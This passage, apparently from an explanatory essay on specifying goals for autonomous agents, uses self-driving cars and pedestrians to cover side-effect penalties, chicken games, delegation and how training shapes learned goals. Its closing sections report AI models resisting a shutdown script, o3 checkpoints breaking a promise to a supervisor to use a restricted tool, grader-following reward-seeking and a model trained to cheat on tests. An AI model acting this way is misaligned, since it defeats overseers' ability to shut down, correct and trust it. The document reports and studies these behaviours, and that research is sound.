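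The agent also has no reason to be careful. Suppose the long way round splits into a wide track worth 1 point and a narrow track worth 1.1, and on the narrow track the agent knocks the person into the river half the time. The agent calculates as if the person stays safely on the path in both cases, so it takes the narrow track. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to damage it.

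They found the same limitation in a simulated recommendation system, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

At the crossing, the designer could have the car calculate its score as though the pedestrian would react as she does to a car that approaches gently. The car would then have no incentive to intimidate her. But if a fast approach makes some people panic and run into the road, the car would ignore this too, so it would underestimate the risk of hitting them and have less reason to be careful.

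The designer could instead ignore the effect of her reaction on delay but keep its effect on collisions. The car might still gain by scaring her back onto the kerb, where it is less likely to hit her. This version is also harder to estimate, because the calculation assumes she reacts in two different ways at once. Experiments generally can't measure this effect without further assumptions, though a simulator can calculate it.

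### Penalising side effects on other people

To make an agent careful of people, a designer has to let people's interests affect its score. Many methods for avoiding side effects do this only indirectly. Attainable utility preservation, for example, penalises an agent for changing its own ability to pursue a range of other goals. A self-driving car may frighten a pedestrian without changing that ability, and it then receives no penalty.

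Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, base the penalty on what other people will be able to do afterwards. When the agent finishes its task, it receives an extra reward of α × F, where α sets how much it cares about others. They compare three versions of F:

- the average of other people's expected future returns
- the expected future return of whoever would be worst off
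- the average again, but with no credit for leaving anyone better off than at the start

They tested the first version in a simulated kitchen, where one agent cooks and another uses the kitchen afterwards. For comparison, they also tested an agent that considered the same future tasks but assumed it would do them itself. The table gives the extra steps the first agent took, followed by those the next agent took.

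| What the first agent considers | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own task | 0, next cannot finish | 0, next cannot finish | 0, next cannot finish | 0, 0 |
| Its own future abilities | 1, 0 | 1, next cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Other people's abilities | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the peanut test, the next cook has an allergy, so the agent has to disinfect the kitchen, not just wipe it clean. In the salt test, a tall agent that considers only its own abilities puts the salt on a shelf that the next cook finds hard to reach. In the cookie test, the agent turns on the oven for the next cook, even though the agent has no need for it.

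The choice of F matters when people's interests conflict. In another test, an agent had to leave a doll somewhere for five others to find. When it used the average, it left the doll near the majority. When it considered only the worst off, it minimised the longest distance anyone had to walk. When it got no credit for improvements, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one of the others.

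Giving no credit for improvements would also stop the robot nanny from earning this extra reward by pushing a child into the water and rescuing her, because she would be no better off than at the start. But if a child was already drowning when the robot arrived and nobody else would save her, the robot would gain nothing by rescuing her.

More care can make outcomes worse. When α was large, one agent worked so hard to help the next that the two agents' average reward fell. Another agent built a fence to protect a neighbour's garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

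A designer using this method for a car would need to estimate what pedestrians value and express it on the same scale as the passengers' time. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that a wrong estimate could make the agent's behaviour harmful, and that the agent may avoid finishing its task to postpone the penalty. Their method also assumes that other people have fixed habits and act only after the agent has finished. But a pedestrian is at the crossing at the same time as the car, and may cross differently once she learns how it drives.

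## Pedestrians who adapt to the vehicle's utility function

The earlier calculations mostly treated the risk of a collision as fixed. On a real street, the risk depends on whether the pedestrian steps out, and she decides partly by predicting what the car will do. Changing u can therefore change her behaviour as well as the car's.

### A game of chicken at the crossing

Suppose the car and a pedestrian reach the crossing at the same time, and each must go or yield without knowing the other's choice. Whoever yields loses 5 seconds. If both go, they collide, and each loses the equivalent of K seconds. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The table gives the car's score first.

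| | Pedestrian yields | Pedestrian goes |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | −5, −5 | −5, 0 |
| Car goes | 0, −5 | −K, −K |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If K is greater than 5, this game has three equilibria. In two of them, one side always goes and the other always yields. In the third, both choose at random. If the pedestrian goes with probability q, the car loses 5 by yielding and an average of qK by going, so it is indifferent only when q is 5/K. The same reasoning applies to the pedestrian, so with K at 500, each side in the third equilibrium goes 1% of the time, and they collide in 1 encounter in 10,000.

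In this mixed equilibrium, each side yields 98% of the time and loses 5 seconds on average, the same as if it always yielded. Their combined loss of 10 seconds is twice what it would be if one side always let the other go first.

It also makes an odd prediction about penalties, because the pedestrian's probability of going depends on the car's K and not on her own. If the designer raised the car's K to 210 million and hers stayed at 500, the car would still go 1% of the time, but she would go only once in 42 million encounters. Real pedestrians would more likely conclude that a car with more to lose was going to yield, and go.

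### Cars that always yield

If a pedestrian knows that the car always yields, her best response is to go. Nobody gets hurt, she loses no time, and the car loses 5 seconds, which is no worse for it than the mixed equilibrium.

The car's wait grows sharply as pedestrians arrive more often. Suppose the car needs a gap of 5 seconds to get through, and pedestrians arrive at random and walk straight out. The car waits an average of 1.5 seconds if one pedestrian arrives every 10 seconds on average, 17 seconds if one arrives every 2 seconds, and more than two minutes if one arrives every second. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Unlike the car that learned to stay parked and never learned to drive well, this one may drive perfectly and still be unable to move because people have learned that they can walk in front of it.

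Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to analyse how pedestrians would adapt to autonomous vehicles. Pedestrians usually give way to cars today, even where they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. According to Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, they could cross with impunity in front of autonomous vehicles, which are never drunk or distracted, provided the vehicles have room to brake. Whether this is bad depends on the principal. Millard-Ball thinks it could encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking, which a city council might want more than a taxi firm would.

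*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a cyclist at a zebra crossing who can tell driverless cars from others. The driverless car gets its highest payoff by stopping, whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist rides across even though the rules require dismounting. In the mixed equilibrium with a human driver, the cyclist yields about 94% of the time. In the paper's simulations, collisions fall as the share of driverless cars rises.

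Michieli and Badia then introduced a 15-point fine for crossing in front of a car, and the equilibrium reversed, so the cyclist yielded and the car went. The fine alone would not have done this, because it cut the value of riding past a stopped car from 20 points to 5, which is still more than the 3 points a cyclist originally got for waiting while the car also waited. They also raised that 3 to 15 and changed the car's utility so that the car gained more by going than by stopping when the cyclist waited.

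Evidence about real road users is mixed. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites several studies in which human drivers left smaller gaps around autonomous vehicles, and one attributed this to drivers exploiting the vehicle's defensive policy. But *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found that pedestrians yielded more often to autonomous vehicles than to human-driven ones, perhaps because the vehicles were unfamiliar. If people start out wary and grow bolder with experience, data from the first months of a service will poorly predict how they behave in later years.

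### Delegating a utility the principal does not share

A manufacturer might try to avoid this problem by giving the car a utility function, u, that differs from the manufacturer's own, U. Suppose a collision is as bad as 210 million seconds of waiting under U, but only 4 seconds under u. The car then scores higher under u by going whatever the pedestrian does, because even a certain collision loses fewer points than a 5-second wait. A pedestrian who knows this will yield. The car never waits and nobody gets hurt, so the outcome scores 0 under U, compared with −5 for a car that always yields.

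This works only if the manufacturer delegates the driving to the vehicle. If its own staff were driving, they would brake for anyone who stepped out, and pedestrians would know that. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in behavioural experiments, delegation to autonomous agents seems to work as a commitment, because people can't change their decisions during the game.

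However, a child, or someone looking at a phone, may step out anyway, and the car will not stop. If this happens more often than once in 42 million encounters, a car that always yields does better under U. No manufacturer could plausibly count on pedestrians being that attentive.

Economists have studied the same idea in business. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) shows that owners of competing firms gain by giving managers incentives that differ from profit. Each owner rewards production by more than it adds to profit when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and by less when they compete on price.

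For example, suppose two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make. The profit on each unit is $90 minus $1 for every unit the two firms produce in total. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 30 units and earns $900. If one owner's incentives commit the manager to 45 units, the other firm's best response is 22.5, and the first firm's profit rises to about $1,012. But if both owners set their managers' incentives this way, each firm makes 36 units and earns only $648.

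Car makers could face the same problem. Two cars whose utility functions both treat a collision as equal to a 4-second delay will crash whenever they meet at a junction. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) describes a milder arms race among human drivers. Other drivers give way to heavy vehicles, so buying one can be rational for someone in a hurry until the others buy them too.

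### Sequential Chicken

A real car and pedestrian have several chances to yield as they approach each other. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, introduced a model of this called Sequential Chicken. In the version that Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, use, it works as follows:

1. Divide each path into boxes, numbered by distance from the point where the paths cross.
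2. On each turn, both sides choose at the same moment between slow (one box) and fast (two boxes).
3. If both are in box 0 or 1 at the same time, each loses U_crash, the equivalent of K. Otherwise they lose only the time they take to get across.
4. Work backwards from these endings. Treat each position as a one-round game whose four possible results are the positions that could come next.
5. Find the equilibrium of each of these games, which gives each side's probability of slowing down at that position.

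With the car y boxes away and the pedestrian x boxes away, step 4 is

v(y, x) = value of the game with results v(y − 1, x − 1), v(y − 1, x − 2), v(y − 2, x − 1) and v(y − 2, x − 2).

Each v is a pair of expected utilities, one for each side, measured in seconds.

When the pedestrian and the vehicle are equally far from the crossing point, each is unlikely to slow down at first, because the other may still do so. The probability of slowing rises towards one half as they get closer. Neither can stop completely in this model, so at the last moment they crash if both slow down, just as they do if both go fast. Each can then only choose at random, which leaves some chance that their choices differ. Once one slows and the other doesn't, the one in front passes first. Pedestrians have a reason to yield because there is always some chance that neither side gives way in time.

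### An experiment with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox tested the model with a small autonomous vehicle that carries one passenger. Each of 27 pedestrians crossed in front of it 20 times. The vehicle used Sequential Chicken to choose between its full speed of 0.2 metres per second and half that speed. The researchers had the pedestrians place one foot in every floor tile to slow them by a similar proportion. The passenger held a handle that cut the power when released.

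The recordings contained 572 observations in which the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide. The pedestrian eventually won in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. This split is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which tends to even out the results.

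Pedestrians behaved much as the model predicts. Hardly any had yielded at 4 metres from the collision point, and nearly all had by the time they reached it. The fit was worse within the last metre, where almost everyone who had not yet yielded did so, while the model predicts that about half would.

The collision cost that best fitted this behaviour was only 3 seconds. If that figure applied at the crossing, pedestrians would walk in front of every car, since being hit would be less bad than waiting 5 seconds. Soni and Fox would expect a real collision to be worth something like millions of seconds, and they give several reasons for the low figure:

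- At these speeds, a collision was very unlikely to injure anyone.
- The participants knew that the passenger could stop the vehicle. All three emergency stops involved people who said they had been testing this deliberately.
- The model counts any meeting in the last two boxes as a collision, so U_crash also covers near misses, which are more common and less serious.

The figure also depends on the size of the boxes, which the researchers adjusted by hand, and on the assumption that people play optimally. Camara and Fox report a similar value, about 3 seconds, from a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people walked towards each other. When participants wearing a headset faced a virtual car, however, the fitted value was close to infinite. A value of K taken from either setting would reflect how dangerous the experiment felt to participants.

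### Threats and personal space

In this model, a car that can only go or yield must sometimes risk hitting someone to make progress. If K is 500, a fleet playing the one-round game would hit 100 people in a million encounters. If K is 210 million for both the car and the pedestrian, the risk would be below one in a quadrillion, far less than the risk from faulty brakes.

The moral objection concerns the designer's intent as well as the size of the risk. Pedestrians fear human drivers because drivers make mistakes, but here a designer would have decided in advance that the car should sometimes keep going when it could have stopped. Camara and Fox call deliberately provoking crashes unethical and warn that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated murder. Fox and colleagues derived the need for a collision risk only for road users who signal through their positions, and suggest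 that other signals could reduce it.

Camara and Fox propose replacing the threat of a rare disaster with a more frequent but much smaller penalty. They mention horns and jets of water but explore intruding on personal space, which extends about 1.2 metres around a person. A threat deters a pedestrian if its probability multiplied by its severity is equivalent to at least 5 seconds of delay. If a close approach is as bad for her as a 30-second delay, the car would have to press on in one encounter in six.

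The car must still be able to stop. Camara and Fox calculate its stopping distance as

d = vt + v²/(2μg)

where v is the car's speed, t its reaction time, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of half a second and μ at 0.7, a car moving at 5 metres per second needs 4.3 metres. To come within 1.2 metres of someone in its path and still be able to stop, it would have to be travelling below about 1.9 metres per second, which is little more than a brisk walk. The idea therefore suits delivery robots on pavements better than cars on roads.

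Camara and Fox say that even the legal status of small deliberate harms is unclear. Using them as a threat also conflicts with the earlier argument that the car's utility should count fright as a harm. If U counts a fright as 30 seconds of lost time, each fright far outweighs the 5 seconds the car saves by pressing on. Leaving aside the pedestrian's own time, the threat is worthwhile only if fewer than one pedestrian in six steps out anyway.

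### Adding the pedestrian's interests to the reward

Crosato, Wei and colleagues, in *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO*, adjust how considerate the car is instead of how threatening. Social value orientation, or SVO, is a psychological measure of how much someone values other people's welfare relative to their own. They express it as an angle, φ, in the reward:

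r = cos φ × r_car + sin φ × r_pedestrian

The car's part gives +30 if the car reaches its goal, −30 for a collision and a bonus for speed. The pedestrian's part is proportional to her walking speed while she crosses in front of the car, and zero otherwise. At 0° only the car's part counts, and at 90° only the pedestrian's would.

They trained nine policies in simulation, at angles from 0° to 80°, and tested each in 100 episodes, with no collisions. The car's behaviour changed noticeably only from about 30°. Below that, it usually went before the pedestrian could start to cross. At 50° both hesitated and sometimes reached an impasse. At 80° the car stopped almost immediately to let her pass. Above 60° the car's average journey time fell again. As in the one-round game, less time was therefore wasted when either side had clear priority than when the two were evenly matched.

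Raising φ to 80° shrinks the collision penalty from 30 points to about 5, because the penalty belongs to the car's part of the utility function. The pedestrian's part rewards her speed, so the car could in principle gain by making her hurry.

The simulated pedestrians reacted to the car's movements but did not learn from one episode to the next that a car with a high angle would stop. Training therefore couldn't show whether real pedestrians would come to exploit the most considerate cars. To find out, a designer would need simulated pedestrians that also learn across episodes, or observations from a street where people have had time to get used to the cars.

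### Delegation games

When several cars share a road, each may have its own principal. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies situations like this, in which several principals each delegate to an agent and the agents then interact.

In their example, two cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beachfront road worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. Suppose each car's utilities are also its passenger's, so that each car serves its passenger faithfully. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took different roads, one passenger would get 6 and the other 2, so by taking turns on the motorway, both passengers could average 4 instead of 3.

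The loss can be much larger. Suppose two cars get 99 points each if both give way and 1 each if neither does. If only one gives way, it gets 0 and the other gets 100. Each car gains one point by not giving way, whatever the other does, so neither gives way and each gets 1 point instead of 99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such a game can lose almost the entire range of possible welfare, even when every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and pursues them perfectly.

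They separate control, which concerns each principal and its own agent, from cooperation, which concerns the agents together. They divide each of these into alignment and capability:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How closely the car's preferences match its passenger's | How much of the utility available to it the car obtains, given what the other cars do |
| Cooperation | How similar the cars' preferences are to one another | How far the cars avoid losses caused by each pursuing its own utility |

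A car has an alignment problem if it takes the motorway when its passenger prefers the sea view, and a capability problem if it tries to find the better road but miscalculates. Any of the four measures can be high while the others are low, so evidence that a car serves its own passenger well doesn't show that a city full of such cars will work well.

Even perfect control and perfectly capable cooperation may not give the passengers the highest total welfare. Multiplying one car's utility by ten doesn't change what it does when it acts alone. But if the cars cooperate by maximising the sum of their utilities, that car will always get the motorway, even if the other passenger needs it more. Manufacturers would therefore have a reason to inflate their cars' utilities, which is another case of strategic delegation.

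Agreements can also fail because each side expects to win. In chicken, a player who believes that the other will swerve has no reason to accept a coin toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for binding commitments that leave both sides at least as well off however they would have played. In one example, a crash gives each player −9, and if only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The players agree to play with tokens instead, and the result determines their real actions and what one pays the other. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so a crash in the token game gives each player −2, and 5 and 1 become 5 and 3. The strategic choices are the same as before, so both players should expect the same play with better results. Two car companies could sign such a contract if they had suitable alternatives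 and a way to make payments, but a company can't sign one with every pedestrian who might step off the kerb.

Sourbut and colleagues also tested their four measures on randomly generated games. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. In small games, alignment mattered more than capability, and it was also much easier to estimate from data. To estimate capability, they had to assume that an observer could watch the agents acting both alone and together, because agents that perform well in one setting may not do so in the other.

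## How training turns an objective into behaviour

A car can have the right utility function and still pass when it should yield. Suppose u subtracts one point for each second of delay and 210 million for a collision, and the principal agrees with both figures. At a crossing where passing carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of collision, passing loses 2,100 points on average and yielding loses 5, so the optimal policy is to yield. But the car starts training without knowing the risk. If it can learn the risk only from its own collisions, it may never have one during training, and so may keep passing.

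### Penalties that training never applies

If the car passes 10,000 times during training, the probability that it never hits anyone is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

About 90% of cars trained this way therefore lose nothing when they pass and 5 points when they yield, so they learn to pass. Raising the penalty to 2.1 billion does not change this, because the penalty never appears in their training data.

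Nearly all of the other 10% hit someone exactly once. Their average loss from passing is then 21,000 points, ten times the true figure, so they learn to yield. A designer who trains ten cars with the same correct utility should expect chance alone to lead about nine to pass and one to yield.

Luck can also make a car too cautious. At a crossing with a clear view, where the risk is 1 in 100 million, passing loses 2.1 points on average and is the better choice. A car that hits someone there early in training may yield from then on and, like the car that learned to stay parked, never find out that it was wrong. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) calls this tendency to neglect an option after an initial bad outcome the "hot stove effect". The paper also notes that researchers train an agent several times with different random seeds but usually reduce the runs to one figure,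 such as average performance. An average would not show that nine of the cars pass and one yields.

Replacing the penalty with a limit on collision risk doesn't help, since a car with no recorded collisions appears to meet any limit. An algorithm that requires statistical proof that the limit is met, like the one Thomas and colleagues tested on insulin doses, would at least detect the lack of evidence. 10,000 passes without a collision show only that the risk is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

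The 90% figure assumes that the car learns about each crossing separately. A neural network also learns from similar situations, so it may learn to yield at this crossing from collisions at more dangerous ones. How much it learns this way depends on the network and its data, so it can't be predicted from u alone. But many learning algorithms limit how much one batch of experience can change the policy, so the policy may change only slightly even after the car hits someone. Once the limit applies, a larger penalty has no further effect.

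*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* states that an agent's exploration determines which policies the reward function evaluates. The size of a penalty therefore matters only for behaviour the agent tries.

### Simulation and oversampling

The car could instead have its collisions in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. In the opinion piece *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to learn first by large-scale imitation and then by reinforcement learning in simulation. Ten million simulated passes would produce about 100 collisions, enough to estimate the risk to within roughly 10%. That is probably a modest number of passes, since Gigaflow drove 1.6 billion km in simulation.

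The car then learns the simulator's risk, which may differ from the road's. Suppose the simulated pedestrians always look before stepping out, so that passing carries a collision risk of 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 100,000. Passing now loses 2.1 points on average, and the car learns to pass. Further simulated driving only makes it pass more reliably. With a penalty of 210 million, the break-even risk is 1 in 42 million, so the simulator has to be accurate enough to put each crossing's risk on the correct side of that figure. Confirming with 95% confidence that a crossing's real risk is below that figure would take about 126 million passes on real roads without a collision.

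Designers can also oversample rare dangers, making them common during training. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 is looking at a phone, passing one of these people carries a 1 in 100 risk of collision, and passing anyone else carries none. The overall risk is then 1 in 100,000, as before. If every simulated pedestrian is looking at a phone, 10,000 passes produce about 100 collisions. With the usual mix of pedestrians, they would probably produce none.

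Passing now seems to lose 2.1 million points on average, so the designer has to divide the losses in these encounters by 1,000 to get back to 2,100. Statisticians call this correction importance sampling. Leaving it out does no harm at this crossing, where the car should yield anyway, but at the crossing with a clear view it would make the car yield unnecessarily. If the car can see the phone, the designer doesn't need the correction. Oversampling changes how often the car meets a distracted person but not how dangerous it is to pass one, so the car can learn to yield to people with phones and pass the others.

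The method works only for dangers the designer has thought of. For example, a car trained in a simulator full of people with phones may learn nothing about a child chasing a ball.

Researchers on language models face the opposite difficulty, because their agents rarely succeed at hard tasks and earn reward. *TrajEvolve* (2026) uses hindsight to refine an agent's attempts and adds the improved versions to the training data. Agents trained this way learned faster, especially early on. The paper attributes this to the extra examples, which the agents would rarely have produced themselves within a practical budget. A car designer could similarly add rare failures to the training data, but would have to know how each added encounter would really have ended.

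### The reward and the learned goal

Even if training includes every kind of danger in the right proportion, the car may learn something other than u. In standard reinforcement learning, the algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy between actions, while the policy receives only observations. After training, the designer can delete the reward function and the car will drive exactly as before. The reward is therefore a test for choosing among policies, and it doesn't by itself determine whether the chosen policy pursues a goal, or which one.

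*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training as a loop that runs many instances of the same model, carries those whose actions earn a reward into the next round, and drops the rest. The result depends only on how often each action earns a reward in each situation. For example, if an automated scorer in a test environment checks only whether the agent completed the task, completing it earns the reward in every situation, including those where a person would have wanted the agent to stop.

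The same idea applies to parts of a policy. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends describing language models by their cognitive patterns, computations inside the model that influence its actions and gain or lose influence through selection. In a car's policy, "brake when there is a person ahead" and "brake when there are white stripes ahead" could be two such patterns.

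Suppose 10% of instances brake for people and 90% brake for stripes, and every pedestrian in training uses a striped crossing. If each round copies the rewarded instances until the places are full, then

new share = old share × (reward frequency of this pattern ÷ average reward frequency)

Both patterns earn the reward equally often, so the fraction is 1 and the shares never change. After a million rounds, 90% of instances still brake for stripes. A larger collision penalty would not change the shares either, because neither pattern causes any collisions.

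Encounters make a difference when the patterns lead to different actions. If someone crosses away from the stripes in 1% of training encounters, the stripe pattern fails in those and its reward frequency drops to 99%. The instances that brake for people then make up half of the total after 219 rounds, or after only 21 if 10% of encounters are of this kind.

The starting shares come from whatever the model learned before reinforcement learning began. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, uses a small mathematical model to study how much these starting conditions matter and illustrates "rich-get-richer dynamics", among other effects. An agent that starts out braking for stripes more often is rewarded for it more often, which strengthens the tendency. Two companies could therefore use the same u and simulator but get cars that behave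 differently because they started from different models.

### A coin at the end of the level

In the classic demonstration, reported by Langosco and colleagues in 2022, a video game agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, as summarised in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

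While the coin stayed at the right-hand end, the goals of getting the coin and reaching that end produced the same behaviour and score, so nothing in the training record favoured one over the other. They lead to different behaviour only if someone moves the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking because the reward function correctly rewarded the agent for getting the coin, and would have given a low score to an agent that ran past it if training had included such a case.

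The problem also occurs in systems that aren't agents. Højmark and colleagues also mention a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise the hospital an X-ray came from instead of the signs of the disease. It would look accurate in any test that used X-rays from the same hospitals.

### Treating every consistent goal as equally likely

If many reward functions fit the training record, a designer might try to predict the car's behaviour by counting them. The simplest assumption is that the car is equally likely to have learned any of them. The predicted probability of an action in a new situation is then the proportion of these reward functions under which that action is best.

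The assumption has attracted most interest in the debate about whether AI agents would resist being switched off. Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome, that staying on gives the agent a choice of 99 others, and that we learn nothing from training about how the agent ranks the 100. If every ranking is equally likely, there is a 1% chance that the agent ranks the shutdown outcome first, and so a 99% chance that it avoids shutdown. This forecast holds even if no one gave the agent a wish to survive, because staying on leads to more possible outcomes than shutting down.

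Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews this debate and argues that both informal and formal arguments for shutdown resistance need substantial further assumptions. Staying on helps with many individual goals, but an agent may have several goals at once, and some, such as respecting people's wishes, may conflict with staying on. What the agent does then depends on which goals it has and how much weight each carries. Thorstad focuses on shutdowns meant to prevent a catastrophe. Arguments that an agent would resist these need even stronger assumptions, because a catastrophe would also frustrate many of the goals the agent might have.

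Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It shows, under six assumptions about rational choice, that an agent that prefers what will happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably act to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. The theorem describes how an agent with given preferences will act, but not which preferences training produces. The equal-likelihood assumption is one way to fill that gap.

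The assumption forecasts behaviour poorly. If there are 20 kinds of encounter at a crossing, and a goal specifies for each kind whether to brake, there are about a million possible goals. If training covers 17 kinds, eight goals remain consistent with it, and four of them require braking in any given untested kind. If training covers 19 kinds, two goals remain, and one of them requires braking in the last kind. The forecast for an untested situation is therefore 50% whatever happened in training. Under this assumption, a car that had braked for pedestrians in coats of 19 colours would have an even chance of driving at someone in a coat of a twentieth colour. Trained networks do far better than that, as the driving agents of Cornelisse and colleagues did in scenarios they had not encountered before.

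The forecast also depends on how one describes the candidate rules. If they are "brake for people", "brake for stripes" and "brake for people on stripes", one rule in three makes the car brake for a person away from the crossing. Splitting "brake for stripes" into separate rules for stripes, signs and flashing lights lowers this to one in five, though the car has not changed.

Shutdown experiments also fit the assumption poorly. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. A prompt telling them to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority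 over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then found that three leading models stopped resisting completely once the prompt explained how to shut down.

A count of goals would have given the same figure for all of these cases, but the actual rates ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the model and the wording. Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task in which no serious harm was possible, so it is also weak evidence about what agents would do when the stakes are high.

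The 99% in the shutdown example depends on how the outcomes were listed, so a designer shouldn't plan around it. Defenders of the assumption can reply that it only expresses ignorance about what an agent has learned. That is reasonable as a warning, because good behaviour in training rules out less than people tend to think.

A better forecast would give some goals more weight than others, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* does. It treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis about trained models because wanting reward is a simple goal that leads to rewarded behaviour without unnecessary reasoning. A variety of related motivations are plausible for the same two reasons, so even a sensible weighting leaves several candidates.

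### Models that follow the grader

Reward-seeking differs from other goals that fit a training record because doing whatever earns reward fits any record. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the designer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the designer's intentions. An evaluator can tell them apart only by making the model believe that what the grader rewards conflicts with what the designer wants.

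Stating the conflict in a prompt is unreliable, since a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training:

1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and some other authority wants the opposite. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law.
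2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each behaved in the way in question.

If R is the rate of some behaviour f, G the grader and D the other authority, the measure is

gap = R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − R(G wants the opposite, D wants f)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains why a second authority is necessary. In early trials, the documents described only one authority at a time. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership changed its coding style after reading that EU law required the change, because it inferred that the leadership would endorse the law. From its behaviour alone, the model would have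 seemed loyal to the EU.

They applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They began with harmless matters of coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more as training went on, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

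Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

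The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task left that rate roughly unchanged, and learning that the grader rewarded honesty lowered it to 9%. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to the documents making honesty more prominent in general.

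The 9% is the more worrying number for a designer. A designer who tested the late checkpoint only while it believed that honesty was to its advantage would wrongly conclude that it also keeps its promises when it believes otherwise.

The measure seems to detect what it should. The researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the right authority every time. In another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a similar version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had taken up cheating less thoroughly.

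The results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader than to the people the grader represents. However, they come from a single training run and mostly from coding, where models have had a lot of practice at being graded, and the trend varied between evaluations. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

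The remedy in the white-stripes example was to add encounters in which the right and wrong goals led to different actions. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this works against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward also earns full reward in the new encounters, so training does not select against it. Training can separate the two goals only where the grader scores a case as the designer would and the model predicts that score wrongly.

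### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. This framework aims to explain which traits spread during training by quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues report testing it on several models and training pipelines. They want researchers to have shared measurements for comparing and testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject. Knowing which pressures make a misaligned trait more common should also help designers address its cause.

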